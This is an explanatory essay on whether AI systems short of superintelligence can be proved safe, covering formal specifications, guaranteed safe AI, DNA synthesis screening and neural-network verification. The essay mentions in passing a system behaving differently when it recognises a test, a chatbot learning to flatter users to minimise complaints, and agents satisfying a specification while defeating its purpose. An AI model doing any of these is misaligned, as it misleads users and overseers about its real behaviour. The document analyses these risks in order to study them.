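# Can AI systems short of superintelligence be proved safe, and what limits the proofs in practice?

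## What does it mean to prove that an AI system is safe?

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof, under assumptions stated in advance, that a system meets a written requirement or that its probability of breaking one is below a given limit. Such guarantees come from formal verification, a method decades older than today's AI. Formal verification uses deduction to show that a program or chip design meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a requirement precise enough for a machine to check a proof against it.

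In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed using mathematical proof to control even superintelligence, meaning an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They reasoned that no machine, however clever, can do what is provably impossible. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a broader family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI. A more immediate question is how much can be proved about the safety of AI systems short of superintelligence, from small neural networks that control a machine to language models that carry out tasks on a computer.

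### A proof and a test

A simple example is a program that computes the absolute value of an integer. If the input is negative, the program flips its sign, and otherwise it returns the input unchanged. The requirement is that the result is never negative.

A tester could run the program on a million integers, see an acceptable answer each time, and still not be certain about the next one. A proof needs two short steps. If the input is below zero, the program flips its sign, which gives a number above zero. Otherwise, the program returns the input unchanged, which is at least zero. Every integer falls into one of these cases, so the requirement holds for all of them, and we can establish this without running the program.

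The example comes from the beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the requirement next to the code, as the line "ensures 0 <= y", and the verifier either constructs a proof or reports that it can't. The guide then replaces the body of the program with a single instruction that always returns 0. This useless program also passes, because zero is never negative. Ruling it out takes a stronger specification, which also requires the result to equal the input or its negation.

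A second program in the guide takes two integers, x and y, and returns their sum and their difference. The sum is supposed to be larger than x and the difference smaller than x. Dafny rejects the program because this is false when y is zero or negative. Once the programmer adds the assumption that y is above zero, the proof succeeds. Dafny then requires proof that any other code using the program gives it a y above zero. Nothing similar guarantees that the physical world will satisfy a proof's assumptions, and much of the argument about AI depends on this difference.

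A verifier may reject a correct program because it failed to find a proof that exists. Declaring a false property proved is the more serious error for safety, and verification researchers call a verifier sound if it never makes this error.

Proofs are easier to check than to find. Tegmark and Omohundro explain that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. If a proof of length 40 over a two-symbol alphabet splits into two independent halves, a search has to cover about two million strings instead of about a trillion, which is why people break proofs into small lemmas. By contrast, the checker for Metamath, a system for machine-readable mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

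This asymmetry matters for AI because the finder of a proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. An opaque or even hostile AI system can propose a proof, and a small program that people understand accepts or rejects it. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle, in which mathematicians and programmers write proofs, work the same way. The trusted base is everything people still have to trust without proof: the checker, the specification, the assumptions, and the machine that runs it all.

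### The three parts of a guarantee

The usual way to assess a powerful AI model is to test it, often by having people try to provoke bad behaviour. Such tests can reveal problems but can't prove that there are none. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but the evidence is weak, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37 percent of the time. Even this conclusion may no longer hold if road conditions change, for instance if other drivers learn that these cars are cautious and start taking more risks around them.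 A system that can recognise a test may also behave differently during one.

Their alternative has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions affect them. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes or checks that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, an AI system is guaranteed safe if these parts together yield a quantitative guarantee about it. The definition adds that the specification should encode the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and be cautious where it can't be exact.

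A door lock is about the simplest case. Tegmark and Omohundro list a lock that opens if and only if someone uses a correct key. Dalrymple and colleagues count a computer that nobody can log in to without correct credentials among the tasks within easy reach. Suppose the lock has a keypad with a random six-digit code, and three wrong entries disable the keypad until the owner resets it.

- The specification: the bolt does not retract for a person who doesn't know the code.
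- The world model: the bolt moves only when the lock's software sends a signal, the keypad passes on the digits as pressed, and a stranger may press any digits in any order.
- The verifier: a program that checks a proof about the lock's software under those assumptions.

A stranger gets three guesses at a code with a million possibilities, so the proved bound on the probability of a violation is three in a million per reset. The lock passes if the owner tolerates a probability of one in a hundred thousand, but fails if the owner tolerates only one in a million, in which case adding a digit to the code would fix it. A stricter reading of the specification, under which the bolt never retracts unless somebody has entered the right code, allows a bound of zero. Most people have this special case in mind when they hear the word "proof".

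The formal version in the paper's appendix has the same structure. A policy π represents the AI system. Given everything the system has observed and done so far, π returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies in a range fixed beforehand as permissible. Because the world model returns a set, the lock example doesn't require a prediction of which digits a burglar will try. The model includes every possibility, and the guarantee has to hold for each.

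Even this example has two gaps. First, a lock that never opens meets the specification, just like the program that always returns 0, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro write "if and only if" into their requirement. Second, the world model leaves out crowbars. That omission is harmless if the specification covers only the bolt, but the proof is worth very little if the specification is about keeping burglars out.

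### How strong a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, by how much safety each would give if it worked. (They rank specifications and world models in a similar way.)

| Level | What the verifier does | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing quantitative | No guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests: ad hoc, then standardised, then generated at random from templates | Evidence about the cases tried |
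| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failure, first from outside the system, then with a view of its internal states | Evidence from cases chosen to be difficult |
| 6–7 | Samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever | A correct answer in the limit |
| 8 | Does the same with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any moment | A usable answer after a finite time |
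| 9 | Proves a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A quantitative guarantee |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | A guarantee that people can check for themselves |

The lock shows why the middle of the scale gives less assurance than it seems to. Testing all million codes on a freshly reset lock is feasible, and because it covers every case, it amounts to a proof about single entries. But there are a million million million sequences of three entries, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 30,000 years. Until then, a tester without some formula for the untested sequences would not know how much assurance the clean results gave. Exhaustive testing is even less feasible for a language model, which accepts inputs many thousands of words long.

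The paper sets level 8 as the minimum for strong guarantees. Level 10 isn't necessary when there is a formal proof, because people need to understand only the short program that checks the proof, not the proof itself. But the definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit of endless computation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the programme, objects to critics who see nothing between certainty and mere estimates. It distinguishes between a yes-or-no proof, a sound bound and a proof of convergence. The distinction is fair, but the post also concedes that with convergence alone, nobody can rely on the estimate at a given moment, since the search may have missed a whole region of failures. Readers should therefore check which kind of guarantee is being claimed when a system is called "guaranteed" safe.

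### Four claims under one name

Suppose the lock now has a camera and a neural network that recognises the residents. "Provably safe" could then mean at least four things. The proof could be about the network itself, showing that a slight change in the light never turns a refusal into an acceptance. It could be about a safeguard around the network, showing that the bolt stays shut between midnight and six whatever the network outputs. It could be about something an AI system has produced, such as lock software written by a language model. Or it could be about effects on the world, showing that no burglar gets into the house.

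In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that even a small language model, with a few billion numerical parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact doesn't help, because the conclusions then no longer apply to the real program. Some properties are still easy to prove, such as that the probabilities the model assigns to words lie between 0 and 1, but proving them doesn't make anyone safer. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree. They expect neural networks to help discover algorithms and proofs, but they expect the provable systems that people finally deploy to be mostly ordinary code.

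A proof about a safeguard avoids this difficulty by ignoring what goes on inside the model. *Containment Verification* (2026) represents the AI system only by the action it emits at each step and proves that a boundary holds for every action the system could express. Because the proof requires no assumptions about the model, it holds however capable the model is. It does depend on an explicit assumption that events at the modelled boundary correspond to what the deployed software does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives examples of properties that suit this approach, such as that an agent can operate only within approved systems or that a process can read only the files it has permission for. The agenda also concedes that verification can't remove all risk, since an agent confined to approved systems may still do something stupid or malicious inside them.

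Proofs about artefacts have the longest record. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a thesis on using language models to write such proofs, reports that provably correct software already ships in cryptography, operating-system kernels and compilers, but remains rare in production. If a language model writes a compiler and the proof of the compiler's correctness checks, the model's character no longer matters to whether the compiler is correct, but the proof does not cover what the model does next.

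Most of the criticism concerns the claim about the world. In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark asked for proof in the strong sense, with harm "impossible according to the laws of physics". *Provably Safe Systems* applies the idea to DNA synthesis machines, which would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds replied that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that even with a proof relative to a world model, somebody must still show that the model fits the world. Some people who take superintelligence very seriously share the doubt. The page *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* on the website If Anyone Builds It answers no, because a proof about real-world behaviour can fail if the people who wrote it were wrong about how the world works.

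Most disputes about provably safe AI fail to separate these claims. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss the requirement that nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials, which they rightly call easy to write down. Within a few paragraphs they move to an AI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons", which seems more plausible than it should because the first requirement was so easy to state. Critics also mix the claims. The title of Hatfield-Dodds's talk dismisses formal verification entirely, but the talk broadly supports using AI to write verified software and objects only to treating that as a substitute for other safety work. When the claims are separated, the two sides agree on a fair amount. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends work on proofs about AI-written code and containment measures, and in the same passage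 says that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced models behave.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose agents

How far any of the four claims can be proved depends on the kind of system it describes. AI systems short of superintelligence fall roughly into two classes. A narrow system does one bounded task with limited inputs and outputs, such as keeping an aircraft clear of other aircraft or deciding whether a door opens. A general-purpose agent, usually built on a language model, does varied tasks by using software tools. The strongest models of 2026 belong to this second class.

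Dalrymple and colleagues similarly distinguish task-specific services from general-purpose assistants. For a task-specific service, engineers can often say what safety means in context, such as a minimum distance between vehicles. An assistant that may give medical advice and also rewrite a payroll system seems to need a general definition of harm, and a world model broad enough to predict when its actions would cause harm.

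The distinction is between systems, though, and the same model can be used in either kind. A language model whose only possible outputs are "open" and "stay shut" is a component of a lock, but with an email account and the ability to run programs, it is a general-purpose agent. The change can be very small. Hatfield-Dodds remarked that all that separates a tool from an agent is a trivial loop that keeps asking a model for the best next action and carries out the answer.

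## Which safety requirements can be written as formal specifications?

Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write formal specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues mention robots that avoid collisions, drones that stay within a safe region, and medical device software. Such requirements are bounded in scope and refer to states that a machine can observe, and nobody can reasonably dispute whether a violation has occurred.

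Take a delivery drone that must stay at least two metres from people. Sensors can measure distance, the requirement covers one drone during one flight, and a violation is any moment at which the distance falls below two metres. With d for that distance, an engineer could write:

P≥0.9999 [ G≤1200 (d ≥ 2) ]

This formula is in probabilistic computation tree logic, one of the languages that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. G≤1200 means "at every moment of the next 1,200 seconds", and P≥0.9999 means "with a probability of at least 0.9999". Specifying secrecy requires comparing several runs of a system, which other formal languages allow. A password stays secret if two runs that differ only in the password look identical to an outsider.

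The drone's formula covers only distance, so the drone would still meet the specification if it dropped a parcel on somebody from three metres up. Every formal version of a requirement leaves something out, and the table below shows how more is left out as requirements become harder to formalise.

| Requirement | What engineers would formalise | What the formal version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Every read and write falls inside memory that the program currently holds | Whether the program does its job |
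| Access control | No session opens without valid credentials | Stolen credentials, and authorised users with bad intentions |
| Keeping a distance | The measured distance never falls below a set number | Harm from further away, and people whom the sensors miss |
| Geofencing of hardware | A chip runs only while a trusted signal places it inside a permitted area | What the chip computes there, and for whom |
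| Functional equivalence of two programs | Both give the same output for every permitted input | Faults that both share, and differences in speed |
| Lawful driving | Ranked rules on speed, right of way and clearance | Standards such as "due care", and situations that nobody foresaw |
| "Gives no harmful advice" | The predicted effect on some measure of harm stays below a limit, or the answer avoids listed topics | Disputed cases, unusual recipients, and harm outside the measure or the list |
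| "Does not deceive" | No statement contradicts what the system internally represents as true | True but misleading statements, and beliefs that nobody can read off from the system |

Requirements are lower in the table when their terms depend more on human judgement. Their position doesn't depend on whether they concern software or the physical world. Keeping a distance is a physical requirement but comes near the top, above deception, which can take place entirely in text.

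Equivalence is a convenient specification when an AI system translates old code into a new programming language, because the old program already defines the required behaviour, including any faults. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even this gets complicated when the two programs differ greatly in structure. For driving, they refer to a "rulebook", a set of formal rules ranked by priority. If the rule against hitting pedestrians outranks the rule against crossing a solid line, the car may cross the line to avoid a pedestrian. A smaller core of rules would still apply in situations the car's designers didn't model. Somebody still has to choose the ranking, because traffic law doesn't always settle it.

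### Getting an easy specification right

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. The obvious requirement is that the output is in order, meaning output[i] ≤ output[j] for any two positions i < j. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two positions to compare.

Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out the empty list, but a program that returns a row of zeros still passes. We can add that every number in the output must come from the input. Given 3, 1, 2, a program may then return 1, 1, 1. So we add the converse, that every number in the input must appear in the output. Given 2, 1, 2, a program may still return 1, 1, 2, which is in order, has the right length and contains the right numbers, but has an extra 1 and is missing a 2. We can instead require each number to occur exactly as often in the output as in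 the input. Together with the ordering condition, this leaves only one acceptable output for every input.

Specifying sorting, a task every programming student knows, took five attempts. The finished specification still permits a program that takes a century to run, or one that sends a copy of the list to a stranger. No verifier would have flagged any of these gaps, because each faulty program met the specification it was checked against. We found them because we already knew what sorting means and could try small examples. People don't have a finished definition of a word like "harmful" to compare a draft against.

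### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of producing a specification from 0 to 7. A pharmacy robot that hands out medicine can illustrate all eight levels.

| Level | Where the specification comes from | The pharmacy robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | There is none | The robot has no stated safety requirement |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions and preferences | Pharmacists watch the robot and decide whether it seems safe |
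| 2 | People write in ordinary language, and a black-box AI system interprets it | "Never hand out a dangerous combination" |
| 3 | People write formal rules for a few manageable properties | The dose never exceeds the maximum in a table |
| 4 | Formal rules rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | The robot gives no sedatives to a customer whom a network classifies as drunk |
| 5 | AI writes the specification in parts, and people check every part | Thousands of rules on drug interactions, each approved by a pharmacist |
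| 6 | People write comprehensive formal rules, with great effort | A full formal account of safe dispensing |
| 7 | The specification captures everything people might want, in every context | The account also covers every exception that anyone would want |

As with verifiers, the ranking doesn't reflect how likely an approach is to succeed. Routine specifications for controllers are at level 3, and nobody knows how to write one at level 7. Level 4 is appealing because it lets formal rules use words such as "drunk", but a proof at that level establishes only that the robot never gives sedatives to a customer whom the network *classifies* as drunk. If the network fails to recognize that a customer is drunk, the robot can give that customer sedatives and still meet its specification.

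The paper's own examples also vary in how close they are to formal specifications. Its specification for code translation is close to something a verifier could use. The entry for a medical diagnosis system lists precise diagnoses, insight into underlying causes and effective treatment recommendations, which is closer to a list of general goals. The paper does acknowledge that some of its examples are ambitious and not yet realised.

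### When the real requirement resists formalising

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the difficulty of formally specifying the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on the person who receives it and on many other facts, all of which the world model would have to cover. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" is also vague, so people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether advice to leave a secure job harmed someone. They find similar problems with the rules that an AI system must never lie and must always follow human instructions.

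Engineers therefore often use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they care about. For harmful advice, the proxy might be the number of user complaints. Proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A chatbot trained to minimise complaints may end up flattering users, since they seldom complain about advice they wanted to hear.

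Stronger optimisation makes this worse. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its true safety plus an independent error, and safety and error both follow the same bell curve around zero. On average, error then accounts for half of any score. Answers that score 4 have an average true safety of 2, and answers that score 8 have an average of 4, so the gap between score and safety doubles from 2 to 4. A system that searches harder for high scores therefore also finds larger errors, and a proxy that is good enough for a weak system may be useless for a strong one.

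As one protection, Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise can stop. This helps, but the specification is still a proxy for the real requirement, and an agent with some other goal may still find plans that satisfy it as written and defeat its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they also have to formalise what a system should be optimised for.

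Another option is to learn the specification from data. In reward learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from human choices or ratings. The function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much people want it. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes no choice worse than another. For most sources of data, the ambiguity remains even with an infinite amount. The results also depend heavily on the algorithm's assumptions about how people choose, and the learned function is usually too opaque to inspect.

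A variant treats the interaction as a game in which the human and the machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The machine then does best by asking questions and accepting correction. A verifier could try to prove that the machine benefits the human within this game, but the proof would again depend on assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

Conservative specifications avoid having to define harm by forbidding much more than necessary. One proposal is that an AI system should have no incentive to influence the outside world. The pharmacy robot could refuse every combination of drugs that isn't on an approved list, even though many others are harmless. Such rules are easier to write than the real requirement, but they also exclude safe and useful behaviour.

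Specifying a whole system instead of its parts can also help. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so the part of a self-driving car that recognises objects has no complete specification. The car as a whole can have one, for instance that it never touches a pedestrian. The proof must still account for the recognition component, but it can use a limit on how often the component fails instead of a definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

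### The dispute over DNA synthesis

Laboratories order synthetic DNA from suppliers or make it on benchtop machines, and a few of the sequences they could request belong to dangerous pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists using AI to design a deadly virus and hiring a laboratory to make its DNA. They want a barrier at every stage, so besides the proof of safety for synthesis machines, they call for design software that produces only molecules "provably safe for humans".

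Critics answered that nobody can supply such a proof, because showing that a new virus is harmless would require simulating it in a complete human body for years. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Defenders replied that the proposal was only to check narrower questions about what a machine is making. They cited the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, whose list of easy early tasks includes synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens.

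"Provably safe for humans" is a broad claim, and the critics were right to read it literally. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues contains the narrow proposal, but also a worked example that is nearly as broad as that claim. In the example, the system must reject any sequence that could help to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model describes the relationship between molecular structure and disease, and the critics say nobody has such a model.

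Written out, the two requirements look deceptively similar:

- Narrow: if the machine makes sequence s, then s matches no entry p on the list L.
- Broad: if the machine makes sequence s, then no use u of s harms any person h.

In the narrow version, the list L is finite and a computer can do the matching, so a verifier can check whether the machine's control software obeys the rule. In the broad version, u ranges over everything anyone might do with the DNA, h ranges over everyone, and defining "harms" would mean formalizing a large part of medicine. A proof of the narrow version is worth having, but how much safety it gives depends on the people who maintain the list.

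In a conservative version, the machine makes only sequences that carry the digital signature of an authority that has reviewed them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks a formal rule before a device acts, and they list signatures among the things it could check. Requiring a signature means nobody has to define harm mathematically, because a committee judges each sequence, but it also delays a great deal of harmless research.

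DNA order screening in 2026 mostly follows the narrow pattern, but uses tests instead of proofs. Gammack, writing from a DNA supplier's point of view in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, says most systems compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack calls this screening useful but largely voluntary, and wants enforceable rules.

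A 2024 US framework tied federal life-sciences funding to conditions on where researchers buy synthetic DNA, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that recipients of that funding must now buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to verify. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This is close to the gate Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, except that NIST will assess screeners by trying to defeat them, not by asking for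 proofs. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for determining them, so a public body decides what the narrow requirement means.

The policy binds only recipients of federal research money. A Senate bill from January would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening from gene synthesis providers generally (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026), and NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Even supporters don't treat screening as a guarantee against harm. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called it only one tool among many and asked for more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*,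 2026).

A change to an American standard for mail-order DNA shows how hard it is to move from the narrow requirement towards the broad one. On 13 October 2026, the standard's test was due to change from what a sequence resembles to what it does. On 2 October, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the guidance meant to make the new standard workable had still not appeared. A supplier can check resemblance with a list and a program, but to apply a rule about function, it needs somebody to say which functions count and how to recognise them.

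### Harmless to everything else

The same debate produced an objection that also applies to ordinary software. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as she intends, for instance that it sends only well-formed requests to other computers. But suppose a database server somewhere has an undiscovered bug that makes it crash after a particular series of well-formed requests. To prove that her program never causes such a crash, she would need a specification that covers every other system the program might reach, including faults nobody knows about. She could forbid the program to affect anything outside itself, but then it would be useless.

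A proof that a program behaves as intended has to cover every input to that program, and a proof that it is harmless also has to cover every other system the program could affect. The second proof is easier when those systems are software, because the complete code of a database server, for example, exists somewhere, while nobody has an equivalent description of the human body.

Tegmark and Omohundro partly answer this by proposing that safety be built into infrastructure as well as into AI systems. If a server's owner proves that no series of requests can crash it, the AI system's programmer doesn't have to prove that the system's requests won't crash it. This division of labour seems right for power grids, banks and computer networks, because their owners can write specifications for the systems they control. It doesn't work for people, because nobody can redesign them to withstand every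 input.

### Specifications written by AI

Tegmark and Omohundro split the production of verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, producing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They want humans to stay in charge of the specification, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing.

We have to trust an AI system more when it translates a safety requirement into logic than when it only searches for proofs. A small program can check a proof, but no program can check in the same way whether a formula captures what people meant, because what they meant isn't yet written in a formal language.

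Dalrymple and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the trust needed. AI systems could propose specifications, criticise drafts, or produce cases on which two drafts disagree. In the sorting example, an AI system might show someone the input 2, 1, 2 with the output 1, 1, 2 and ask whether the output is acceptable. Anyone can answer that, even someone who would never notice the flaw in the formula. The method works less well for harmful advice, where people may also disagree about concrete cases.

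The paper also outlines a way to train models to translate informal mathematics into formal statements. A language model translates a statement, and a second model tries to prove the translation. The translation counts as correct if the proof succeeds and the formal statement is useful for proving the same kinds of further results as the informal original. The second condition is needed because a mistranslation can be easier to prove than the original, just as "the output is in order" is easier to satisfy than "the output is the input in sorted order". According to the paper, the translation models available in 2024 were not yet good enough to start this process.

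Mathematicians can check a formalised theorem against the many theorems related to it, and a wrong translation soon fails to fit them. But an engineer who formalises "the assistant gives no harmful advice" has hardly any agreed consequences to test the specification against.

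## What can be proved about a neural network itself?

Some well-known theorems seem to rule out proofs about neural networks. The most general is Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no single checker can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever outputs a negative number. Take any program P and build a new program that runs P, discards its output and then outputs −1. The new program outputs a negative number exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that, so the checker cannot exist.

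But the theorem applies to a checker that must handle every program and always give an answer. An engineer needs a proof about one program, and can choose one that makes the proof easy. Dafny, for instance, avoids conflict with the theorem by rejecting some correct programs. The programmer then rewrites the code or adds hints until the proof succeeds.

Many neural networks fall outside the theorem for a simpler reason. In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a fixed series of layers without loops. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum. The calculation therefore always ends after the same number of steps. If the inputs also lie in a bounded range, a computer could in principle try all of them, since it stores each number in a limited number of bits. For a fixed network, the obstacle is the amount of computation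 required, because even five inputs of 32 bits each have more than 10^48 combinations, too many to try in practice.

### Two arguments about more capable systems

A newer result applies Turing's argument to AI. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in their title, which they define as follows:

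- Safe: the system never makes a false claim. It answers each problem correctly or declines to answer.
- Trusted: people assume that the system is safe.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI): whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

Their simplest example is deciding whether a program always finishes. Call the AI system A, and write a program G that asks A whether G itself always finishes. G runs forever if A answers yes, and stops at once if A gives any other answer. A "yes" would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G always stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G finishes, but A can never give that answer. Humans can therefore solve a problem that A can't, so A is not an AGI under the definition.

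This version assumes that A always finishes and makes no random choices. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without those assumptions, and extend it to planning, finding routes through networks, and systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. "Safe" here is close to what verification researchers call sound, and has nothing to do with harm. A system that always answers "don't know" is safe in this sense, and the proof takes one line. The theorem shows that a safe and trusted system must fail to solve some problem that humans can solve, and the proof constructs that problem from a program that refers to the system itself. A narrow system that keeps aircraft apart never has to judge such a program or match humans at everything, so the theorem doesn't limit what engineers can prove about it. Panigrahy and Sharan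 note that looser definitions might allow all three properties at once.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further and argues that humans can't fully control advanced AI. He deliberately analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety isn't enough when human survival is at stake. He reasons that a solution to the hardest case would also handle the easier ones. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the easier cases are unsolvable if the hardest one is, and he doesn't claim that it does. He says that engineers can verify a fixed noughts and crosses program from its source code, and calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". He leaves the cases in between for later work. These include the networks that engineers verify today, which are much closer to the noughts and crosses program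 than to a superintelligence.

### Why checking a network is expensive

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of networks with these units is NP-complete. For such problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Here, a solution is a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, but ruling out every counterexample can take far longer.

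The difficulty arises because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let the inputs a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false, and take the condition "a or b or not c". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when c is true and a and b are false, which is the only case where the condition fails, and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit for each condition can add up the failures, and a few more units can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The total can then be zero exactly when some assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, the first problem proved to be NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no fast general method for it exists.

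NP-completeness describes the worst case, though. Programs that solve satisfiability problems often do well on practical examples, and Katz and colleagues hoped the same would be true of verifying networks, since people don't usually train networks to encode such problems.

### Bounds and branches

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how verifiers work:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

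Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires y to be at most 1.5. The simplest method works out a range for each number separately. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second unit, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the specification.

Reaching 2 would require x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 to both equal 1, which is impossible. The ranges are too wide because the method ignores that both units depend on the same inputs. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods based on such overestimates can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

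We can repair the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit outputs 0, and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 is smaller than x2, the first unit outputs 0, and y equals x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

Splitting works because a ReLU network is a linear formula once we know which units output zero. A unit is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative. Each undecided unit may be on or off, so n of them give up to 2^n combinations, and in the worst case the verifier has to deal with each one. In the example, one comparison settles both units, but there are few such shortcuts in larger networks. Ten undecided units give up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

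Better bounds make many of these splits unnecessary. Modern verifiers don't just keep a range for each unit. They also find straight lines that lie above and below its output, and express these lines in terms of the network's inputs. This is called linear bound propagation. If z lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives:

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

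The inputs cancel, and the verifier obtains the exact maximum without splitting at all.

Straight-line bounds can be too loose to prove a true specification, such as y being at most x1 + x2. When both inputs are 0, x1 + x2 is 0, but the bound above still allows y to be 1, so the proof fails. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If x1 is at least x2, then y is x1 − x2, which can't exceed x1 + x2 because x2 isn't negative. The other case works the same way.

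Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole range of inputs and stops if they prove the specification. If they don't, it splits on an undecided unit and computes new bounds for each branch, which are usually tighter because one more unit is settled. Once the bounds prove the specification for a branch, the verifier doesn't need to split it further. With 20 undecided units there are about a million combinations, and proving a branch after three splits removes about 131,000 of them at once. The search also ends if the verifier finds a counterexample.

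The best-known verifier of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The alpha part tunes the lines. For example, a line below an undecided ReLU may have any slope between 0 and 1, and the program searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bound. The beta part uses the decisions from earlier splits when computing the bounds. The program runs on graphics processors, which can work through many branches at once.

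### From aircraft networks to the 2026 competition

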